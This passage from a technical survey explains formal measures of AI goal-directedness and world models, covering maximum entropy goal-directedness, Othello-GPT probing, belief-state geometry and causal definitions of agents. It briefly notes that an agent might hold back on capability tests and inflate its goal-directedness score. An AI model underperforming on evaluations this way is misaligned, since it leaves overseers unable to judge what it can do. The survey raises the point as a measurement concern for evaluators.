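A difference in description length converts directly into odds. For the straight path the difference is 6.85 nats, which gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. The slow journey to the blue balloon counts as agency because the balloon was hard to reach, so even a poor route was unlikely to get there by accident. The calculation only compares the two descriptions with each other. For the random walk it gives a device a probability of 0.92, although neither description fits the walk well, since both are longer than the 139 nats needed when each move is simply given a probability of ¼.

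Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle follow the walls. The device description fit this behaviour much better than the goal-based one, although they admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid the walls. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals they included, but adding it probably would not have helped much, because most moves in open space avoid walls, while the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts the exact move.

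The path with a change of goal is more worrying, because the triangle's moves are the same in both rows and the verdict depends on whether the observer included agents that change goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a more general objection. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because behavioural measures depend on assumptions built into the formal definitions of goals and agents. Orseau and colleagues accept the premise and call their definition relative. The verdict is still far from a matter of taste, because an observer who starts with Orseau and colleagues' hypotheses and watches the triangle run in circles has to accept odds of hundreds of millions to one against its being an agent.

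### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott, who suspected that agency would have a neat formalism, later helped propose one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The paper drops the comparison with devices and defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The calculation needs three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's decision, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The candidate utility function U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

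The next step is to predict how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every achievable level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the greatest entropy. This adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond how well it does. A policy could reach the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right, but the most random such policy succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. The set of predictions therefore contains one policy for each success rate q between 0 and 1.

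The investigator then looks for the member that best predicts the real mouse. If the real mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p, the average score of prediction q, in bits, is

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

This is highest when q = p, where it equals −H(p). Guessing at random scores log₂ ½ = −1. The measure is the difference between the two:

MEG = −H(p) − (−1) = 1 − H(p).

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 1 bit, one that moves at random scores 0, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 1 − H(0.8), or about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and give the same results as 0.69, 0 and 0.19 nats. Someone who sends a record of the 80% mouse's moves to a person who knows where the cheese was can save 0.28 bits per move by mentioning that the mouse tends to go for it. This is the same saving as for a picture in which 20% of the dots break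 the rule.

Being predictable is not enough for a high score. A mouse that always goes left is easy to predict, but it reaches the cheese only half the time. The most random policy with that success rate is a coin toss, so the mouse's score for cheese is 0.

The general definition adds up the scores over all of a system's decisions:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π′(decision | what the system observes) − log(1/n))].

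Here π is the real policy, n is the number of available actions, and the maximum is over the policies π′ in the set of maximum-entropy predictions for U. With a single decision, these have the form

π′(a | s) ∝ e^(β · E[U | a, s]),

which is Baker and colleagues' formula for a planner that makes mistakes, with utility in place of cost. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, β is ln 2.

When the system makes a sequence of decisions in a Markov decision process, each action's value has to include what it makes possible later. The calculation starts from the last decision and works backwards:

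Q(s, a) = E[U + (1/β) log Σ e^(β · Q(s′, a′))], summed over the next actions a′.

The term with the logarithm is close to the value of the best next action when β is large, and allows for future mistakes when β is smaller. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β · Q(s, a)). The algorithm finds the best β by raising it when the real system gets more utility than the predicted one and lowering it when the real system gets less, until both get the same utility.

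Fitting β keeps the score from depending on the units of U. If an investigator fixed β at 1, doubling U would raise the score for a mouse that always reaches the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018 nats, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed although only the units had changed. When β is fitted, the algorithm halves it when U doubles, and the score stays the same.

### What the score does and does not distinguish

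MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying U by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. They also prove that the score is never negative, that it is 0 if the policy is uniformly random or if the system's decisions cannot affect U, and that a policy reaches the maximum, Σ log n over its decisions, if it is the only optimal one.

The multiplier in the first result can be negative, which turns "get the cheese" into "avoid the cheese". A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 1 bit for wanting it, the same as a mouse that always reaches it, and a mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time scores 0.28. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They add that someone who disagrees can multiply the score by −1 whenever the system does worse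 than random, which would give the two mice that tend to avoid the cheese −1 and −0.28. The footnote's defence works if the question is whether the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour at all. Predicting what the mouse will do next requires the sign, which is still available from the fitted β. For the mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time, β is −ln 2.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because a longer task offers more evidence. A mouse that is right in 80% of ten separate choices scores about 2.8 bits, while a more reliable mouse that makes only two choices and is always right scores 2 bits. Scores from tasks of different sizes should therefore be divided by their maximum, or by something like it, before they are compared.

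If the investigator doesn't know the goal, the definition takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as every function of some chosen variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three such functions, which favour getting it, favour missing it, or are indifferent. If the investigator adds the mouse's final position as a variable, the score of the mouse that always goes left rises from 0 bits to 1, because the goal "be on the left" predicts its behaviour perfectly.

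MacDermott and colleagues prove a consequence of taking the maximum this way. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. For example, a system with a goal for next week is at least as goal-directed about tomorrow's state of the world, provided it can affect next week only through that state. Investigators can therefore find evidence of goals without looking far into the future, but they can't tell from a high score whether an outcome is the system's final goal or a means to something else.

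### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent has to get from the top-left corner to the top-right without falling off a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, the wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated one score for this reward and another for the best utility function they could find among functions of the agent's position, which they represented with a small neural network.

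The first experiment varied how often the policy departed from the optimal action. As the policy approached randomness, goals became almost no help in predicting it. When the exploration rate ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to about 0.01, and the score for the best-fitting utility function fell from 26.1 to about 0.09.

MacDermott and colleagues then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four along the top row and the last column. For optimal policies, the score for the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as the goal grew. It fell overall, despite the slight rise at the end, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and reaching those particular squares was still hard.

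The two experiments together suggest that, even with the right goal on the list, the score can depend heavily on how the investigator expects a system to fail, which the paper does not discuss. An optimal policy for the single goal square scored 37.8, but one with ε = 0.1 scored only 2.4 for what appears to be the same reward. A likely reason is that the maximum-entropy policies seldom make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while a policy that errs at a fixed rate errs just as often beside the cliff. Matching its poor results requires a β so low that the predictions become nearly random everywhere. *Agents and Devices* assumes a fixed error rate, which would suit such policies much better.

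### Unlisted goals and incompetent agents

A system can be highly capable and still score close to zero. Suppose a mouse always goes to whichever side has water, and the water's position is independent of the cheese's. The mouse finds the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese is 0. An investigator who didn't think of water would conclude that the mouse wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A high score for some outcome is good evidence that the outcome matters to the system's behaviour, but a low score shows only that the listed goals don't predict that behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a goal that nobody has thought of.

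Considering more candidate utility functions, for example with a neural network that can represent many of them, partly solves this problem but has two drawbacks. First, the search for the best function can get stuck, so it may miss a goal that is in the class, and the result is only a lower bound. Second, a class that is too broad is useless. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore be uninformative.

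The opposite worry is that a system that tries hard but fails can get a low score. For example, the mouse that is right 80% of the time might always follow its sense of smell, which is itself right 80% of the time. If the investigator treats the mouse as seeing the cheese, it scores only 0.28 bits. If the investigator includes the smell as a variable and treats the decision as a response to the smell, the mouse's policy is the only optimal one and it scores the full bit. Dennett describes this adjustment, in which we correct our view of what someone knows before we doubt that they are rational.

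A mouse that has a perfect sense of smell but follows it only 80% of the time would produce exactly the same record of moves and cheese. No analysis of that record can distinguish poor ability from a weak goal, so an investigator has to test the mouse's sense of smell separately before making the adjustment.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) builds such tests into the definition. It measures an agent's capabilities separately, then compares the agent's performance on the main task with what it could have achieved by using them fully. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and anything worse than random is negative. For the mouse with the unreliable nose, random performance is 50% and the best it can do is 80%, so it would score 1. If it reached the cheese only 65% of the time, it would score 0.5. These scores are accurate only if the capability tests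 are. If an agent held back in those tests too, they would underestimate its capabilities and its score would be too high. The error would be detectable from the score only if the agent did better on the main task than the tests implied it could, which would put its score above 1.

Measures without such a correction reflect ability as well as goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves in a grid with the optimal policy, and finds that accuracy falls as the grid gets bigger and the obstacles denser. Adding an obstacle doesn't change the task's goal, so accuracy presumably falls because the task is harder.

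### Convergence to a target

MEG also depends on the situations in which the investigator observes the system. A mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit for cheese if the cheese is always on the left, but 0 if the cheese starts to appear on either side. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that looking at how behaviour changes under interventions may help.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from any point in a broad range of starting configurations (the *basin*) and despite perturbations along the way. A thermostat, heater and room together fit this definition well, because the room returns to the set temperature from a wide range of temperatures, and does so again after someone opens a window.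 The mouse that always goes left does not fit the definition if the target is "the mouse is at the cheese", because it can miss the cheese when someone moves it.

This definition doesn't require a utility function or a model of rational choice, but it does require a target. The wiki article *Defining optimization* raises the problem that, after any process has ended, someone could claim that its exact outcome was the target. Requiring a broad basin deals with most such claims, since one run from one starting point doesn't show that other starting points lead to the same place. Requiring a small target set also excludes cases like gas released into a room, which spreads out from almost any starting arrangement, because nearly all the possible arrangements are spread out.

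The definition doesn't specify how small the target must be, how broad the basin must be, or which disturbances count. It also includes very simple systems. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions count motion towards any attractor as optimization, where an attractor is a set of states to which a system returns from all nearby states. A stone in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if someone pushes it, so the stone and the valley together are an optimizing system on Flint's definition. On Orseau and colleagues' approach, the stone is a device, because physics predicts its path better than a goal does.

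Flint considers the whole system jointly, "engine and object of optimization", without looking for a separate agent inside it. This makes the definition easier to apply to physical systems that have no clear boundary between a mind and its surroundings, but harder to use for attributing a goal to one part. A bookkeeper and an accounting program together correct a company's accounts, and keep doing so when new errors appear, but few people would conclude that the program wants correct accounts. A language model that works as an agent raises the same problem, because the surrounding program, the instructions and the people who check its work all help to bring about the result. An investigator could swap the model for another and keep everything else the same to find out what the model contributes, but the definition doesn't include a step for separating the contributions of different parts.

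## The view that a world model is a step in the network's computation

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a network as having a world model if some of the numbers it computes between input and output correspond in a simple way to the state of the world. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ in whether they have a world model. By contrast, an observer can apply most of the earlier criteria by watching what a system does.

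### Building the definition

Their example is a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the set of possible states of a living room, including the robot's position. A camera turns the state of the room into an image, which defines an observation function α from W to the set X of possible inputs. The network is a function from X to the set Y of possible motor commands.

An investigator splits the network at some layer. Z is the set of possible activations at that layer, f₁ is the function the network computes from the input to that layer, and f₂ is the function it computes from that layer to the output. The network's output on input x is f₂(f₁(x)).

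The proposed model M is the robot's position on a floor plan. A function φ takes the actual room to a position on the plan, and a function g takes the activations to a position on the plan. The activations contain the model M if both routes from the room to the plan give the same answer:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w in W.

```
X --f₁--> Z --f₂--> Y
^         |
α         g
|         v
W ---φ--> M
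```

The equation will hold only approximately for a trained network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this and say that how close the match must be depends on the context.

Without limits on g and φ, almost any network would satisfy the definition. Suppose the activations were an exact copy of the camera image. A complicated enough g could work out the robot's position from the copy, and the equation would hold even though the network had computed nothing. If φ could be any function, M could be meaningless, because an investigator could pick an activation at random, let g return its value, and define φ as whatever function of the room produces that value.

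Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require g and φ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The usual choice for g is the linear functions (weighted sums plus a constant), which makes g a linear probe. A stricter choice would let g read only a single neuron, and a more lenient one would let g be a small neural network. Because the world usually can't be described mathematically, they suggest choosing φ from functions that a person can understand, such as "where the robot is on the plan".

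### Learned, emergent, causal and local models

A model can meet this definition and still be uninteresting, for example because the input already contained it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model *learned* if no simple function h computes it directly from the input x, meaning that no such h satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)).

They warn that inputs contain more information than people expect. For example, simple linear summaries of how often pairs of words occur near each other in a large body of text already give a rough model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. So Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes can recover places and dates from a language model's activations doesn't by itself show that the world model was learned in the required sense.

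Their other warning comes from a theorem by Floris Takens. Suppose a system's state consists of n numbers, and an instrument records only one quantity at each moment. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. The state of a pendulum is its angle and speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. If a network trained to predict the next angle had activations that also tracked the speed, this would be less impressive than it looks, because a list of successive angles contains the same information.

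Comparing functions of X with functions of Z can be unfair, because Z may have many more dimensions, which give a linear function more weights to adjust. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control based on work by Hewitt and Liang, which replaces f₁ with a random function into Z and trains a new probe to read off the same M. If the new probe fails where the original succeeded, the original's success probably depends on what the trained layers compute.

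A network may also contain a world model only because its task requires one. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment by its last layer, so finding it there is unsurprising. A model is *emergent* if no simple function h computes it from the network's output, meaning that no such h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z).

Even if a model is learned and emergent, the rest of the network might not use it. A model is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, meaning that some function ψ satisfies ψ(g(z)) = f₂(z). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this may be achievable for synthetic tasks but doubt that anyone will find such a model in ChatGPT. A model is *causal* if it determines at least some non-constant aspect of the output, meaning that some ψ satisfies ψ(g(z)) = k(f₂(z)), where k extracts that aspect.

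Their example of a causal but incomplete model is a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When the researchers fixed it at 0, the network generated negative continuations, and when they fixed it at 1, it generated positive ones. The neuron controlled the tone of the text but not the exact characters.

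Finally, a model is *local* if the conditions hold only for some states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that a local model is the most we can expect from a general-purpose system.

### A network with three input bits

Suppose the world consists of three switches, a, b and c, each set to 0 or 1. A network receives all three values and outputs c · XOR(a, b), where XOR(a, b) is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same. One network that does this has three activations in its middle layer,

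z₁ = max(0, a + b), z₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), z₃ = c,

and outputs max(0, z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃ − 1).

Let M be XOR(a, b), and call a function of the input, the activations or the output simple if it is linear. The function φ is simple in the other sense, because the question "Are the first two switches set differently?" is easy to understand. The activations contain M, since z₁ − 2z₂ equals M for every input.

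The model is learned, because XOR is not a linear function of the input. Any linear function h of the input satisfies h(0, 0, c) + h(1, 1, c) = h(0, 1, c) + h(1, 0, c), but for XOR the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. The table helps with the other conditions.

| a and b | c | M = XOR(a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

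The model is emergent, because the output can be 0 for either value of M, so no function of the output can recover M. But it isn't causal over all inputs. The output is always 0 or 1, so any aspect of it that varies must distinguish the two. When a and b differ, the output can be either, depending on c, so M doesn't determine it.

This use of "causal" is stricter than the everyday one. If an investigator changed the activations so that z₁ − 2z₂ went from 0 to 1, the output would change whenever c was 1, and most people would call that a causal effect.

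If we consider only the inputs with c = 1, the output equals M, and the model is causally complete. It is still learned, but it is no longer emergent, because the output is the model. Neither choice of inputs gives a model that is both emergent and causal.

Choosing a richer model removes the difficulty. The pair (XOR(a, b), c) is learned, emergent and causally complete over all inputs, although c comes straight from the input. In general, a model can be both emergent and causal if it determines the output but contains information that can't be recovered from the output. For example, the position in a board game determines which moves are legal, but usually can't be recovered from a list of those moves.

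### Why a perfect lookup table has no model

A program could predict the board after any sequence of tic-tac-toe moves by looking the sequence up in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, even though it never makes a mistake. They argue that disputes about world models are really about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike those in the test. Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, test for world models through behaviour. For goals, the approach of Orseau and colleagues also led to the opposite conclusion about lookup tables, classifying one that plays tic-tac-toe as an agent.

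The formal definition may not exclude every such table. Someone could build one as a network with a separate activation for each possible sequence of moves, equal to 1 for the current sequence and 0 otherwise. A linear function could then give the right board for every sequence, because its weights could store the answers. Ordinary precautions would expose this. A probe trained on some of the sequences would fail on the others, because it would have learned no weights for their activations. Hewitt and Liang's control would also expose it, because a probe would do just as well using the outputs of a random function into that many dimensions.

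### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence of a world model inside a network predates this definition. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

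The researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings and trained again, the error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

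To look for a model of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

The researchers then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

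Such interventions are essential here because the board determines the legal moves in ordinary games. In those games, if a probe can read the board and the network predicts legal moves, the equation for a causally complete model will hold even if the network never uses its representation of the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend checking causality on activations that normal inputs don't produce. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives an example of the problem. Even a single-layer network encoded the board linearly, but only deeper networks used that information to predict moves.

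In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes also work on Othello-GPT when trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on colour.

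The three-switch example helps explain the difference. A disc's colour is the XOR of whether it is "mine" and which player is about to move, and no linear function of those two can compute it. So if the simple class is linear probes, Othello-GPT fails the definition when M records the colour of each disc and passes when M records whose disc it is, although each description is easy to work out from the other. The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

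The result seems to hold for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

The explanation of how Othello-GPT works has changed more. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicts the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be read. This becomes more common towards the end of the game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move and there may be shortcuts that don't need the full board. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these endgames, so it appears to use both the board and the shortcuts.

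Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for shortcuts in individual neurons. They describe one neuron, found in earlier work, that responds when a disc has just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is reasonable but sometimes wrong. In the layer where the method worked best, short decision trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit).

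They also switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern did. The rules matter, but the network usually has other ways of finding the move.

A network that uses a collection of local rules can still have a world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because their definition doesn't restrict how f₁ computes the board. They accept that networks may mix a world model with brittle heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of the behaviour. But they also wanted the concept to be relevant to whether performance generalises, and there is less reason to expect generalisation from a network that works out the board using hundreds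 of square-by-square rules than from one that has learned the general rule for flipping discs.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the board. In many other settings, the inputs leave the state of the world uncertain, so the best a network can do is represent how probable each state is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks do this.

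Their data came from hidden Markov models. At each step, such a model emits a symbol and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on the current hidden state. After every symbol, an ideal observer updates its probability for each hidden state, as in a POMDP but without actions.

One simple process repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of ⅓ for each of the three stages. If the first two symbols are 0 and then 1, the observer can be certain that the random bit is next. If they are 1 and then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the observer's beliefs give different predictions for the symbol after that, which is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a ¼ probability of being 0 in the second.

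Shai and colleagues argue that even a network trained only to predict the next symbol benefits from keeping such beliefs apart, because a distinction that doesn't affect the current prediction may be needed for a later one.

The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a process with three hidden states. Each belief about these states is a point in a triangle, and the set of all beliefs an ideal observer could reach forms a fractal. A linear function of the network's 64 final-layer activations reproduced this fractal, which appeared gradually during training. A function fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the function again, it mapped everything to the centre of the triangle, so a linear function can't produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

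In that process, however, the next-symbol probabilities determine the beliefs linearly, so the model isn't emergent if we count those probabilities as the network's output. Their other process, which emits two random bits followed by their XOR, avoids this problem because many of the 36 beliefs an ideal observer can have give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues compared distances between beliefs as represented in the network with distances between the true beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31.

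This is better evidence of an emergent model, but the researchers could find the model only by combining the activations of all the layers, so it's hard to identify it with one step of the computation. They also didn't intervene on the activations, and they say they haven't shown that the network uses these beliefs to do Bayesian updating.

Later researchers have extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets a transformer's attention mechanism, which passes information between positions in the input, as moving information around the space of beliefs. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models without training them further. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models,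 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then recover the ideal observer's beliefs, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

Balcells and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 positions, but one of the models has 4,096 activations at each position in a layer, so a linear function could have fitted the training positions perfectly whatever the activations contained. Only the results on the other 4,000 positions count as evidence. The control probes, for shuffled or random beliefs, failed on those 4,000, as they should.

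But probes also did surprisingly well in another control. The researchers fed the models sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before, then trained probes to recover the beliefs that the original process would imply given the last few letters. Probes on the original sequences usually did better still, by roughly the amount the theory predicted, so this advantage is a better guide than the raw R².

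Balcells and colleagues did intervene, by editing the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. This doesn't settle whether the whole belief is causal, because a belief includes the next-letter probabilities, which alone could have caused the shift. The researchers say it's still unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. This is close to the difficulty with the three switches, because the part of the belief with the best evidence of being causal is the part that can already be read from the output.

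### Choices left to the investigator, and actions

The Othello-GPT case shows that whether a network counts as having a world model depends heavily on the investigator's choice of M and of the simple functions. The choice of φ is even vaguer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that nobody has a complete list of the functions people can understand, and that notions such as "is socially toxic" are hard to formalise. An investigator who keeps widening the class of allowed functions until a probe succeeds will find a model almost anywhere. Even a successful probe does not settle what makes M a model of the room rather than of the camera image.

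The definition also leaves out actions. The vacuum cleaner's network could represent the robot's exact position without representing what would happen if the robot turned left. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg left actions out deliberately to keep the definition minimal, and they hope someone will extend it to cover actions and their results. Jacob Andreas ranks models by the questions they can answer, and in his ranking this definition describes a map rather than a simulator.

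The survey *World Models* (2026) uses "world model" in the stronger sense from reinforcement learning, which includes the effects of actions. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers have converged on the weaker meaning, a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. So a successful probe for that state doesn't refute a sceptic who denies that language models have world models in the survey's sense.

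Othello-GPT comes slightly closer to fitting the stronger meaning. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this representation changes its predictions. But that move has already happened, and to plan ahead, a network would need to represent the effects of moves not yet made.

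## The view that a goal must be found in the mechanism

Suppose someone runs the maze network on a million mazes and stores its moves in a lookup table. The table makes the same moves as the network on those mazes, so any score calculated from the moves, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the same for both. But the network will also move the mouse in a new maze, for which the table has no entry. People who think this difference matters conclude that a criterion for goals must consider how a system produces its actions.

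Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make the same point by comparing a sponge larva with a grain of sand. The two could move through the water in similar patterns, but the larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, while the current carries the sand. Chai and Railton therefore define an agent by its internal architecture.

### Whether the policy would change

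In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Everything the rock does fits the description "it wants to stop the water", but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

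They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

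An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables: the mouse's decision D, its position X, and whether it gets the cheese, U. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each, which represents the rule that determines it. The rule for X is the slipperiness p, the rule for U is the cheese's distribution q, and the rule for D is the mouse's policy. The investigator changes one rule and checks whether another changes in response.

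```
  +---------------------------+
  v                           |
policy <-------- p            q
  |              |            |
  v              v            v
  D -----------> X ---------> U
```

If q drops to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this will switch to left. If p drops to 0.25 instead, the mouse should also choose left, because it will probably slide to the right. The policy depends on both p and q, so the graph has an arrow from each to the policy. These arrows point the opposite way from the ordinary ones, because the mouse chooses its action for its later effects.

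A further test separates the mouse's goal from its means, which maximum entropy goal-directedness could not do. The investigator hands out cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so its policy stops responding to p. The mouse's position must therefore have been only a means. The policy's response to q can't be removed in the same way, because nothing in the graph comes after the cheese. The investigator also checks that the policy does not respond to q when the mouse's choice has no effect on its position. If this holds, the procedure labels D as a decision and U as the decision's goal.

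Kenton and colleagues use such graphs to correct earlier analyses. One proposal for a safer recommender system was to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers fit that model to data about past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. The ordinary graph is the same whether or not the policy depends on people's responses, but the graph with mechanism variables has an extra arrow when it does.

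They also prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change the investigator makes, which requires the agent to know about the change. In practice, the mouse would need many trials on the new ice. If it failed to adapt, the investigator would have to work out whether it had no goal or had not yet noticed the change.

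The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the graph. If the cheese is left out, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. Many reinforcement-learning systems have one component that picks actions and another that estimates how good they are. The procedure identifies these components as two agents with different goals in a detailed graph, but as a single agent in a coarser one.

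### The thermostat and its designer

If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room was too cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a thermostat is not an agent. By their definition, however, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because a designer who had known about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently.

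They reach the same conclusion about most networks trained by reinforcement learning. If someone swapped the effects of "left" and "right" in the maze, the trained network would still choose "right" when the cheese was on the right, and the mouse would walk away from it. Training in the altered maze would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent but the finished network generally does not. The lookup table for tic-tac-toe doesn't count as an agent for the same reason. The rock in the pipe, however, would be part of an agent if a plumber had picked it for its size.

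Kenton and colleagues admit that considering how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Looking at that process helps explain why a network behaves as it does, but it is less helpful for predicting what a finished network will do next, because the training that would have adapted the network is over.

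A language model acting as an agent, by contrast, can pass this test after its training is finished. Someone can tell it in its input that a command now deletes files instead of copying them. If it then stops using the command to make copies, it has adapted with no change to its parameters.

The test requires good behaviour in many more situations than an ordinary record covers, but it still sets no condition on the system's parts. A table with a separate entry for every possible description of how actions work would pass, because it would switch to the right policy each time.

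### Reading internal states as beliefs

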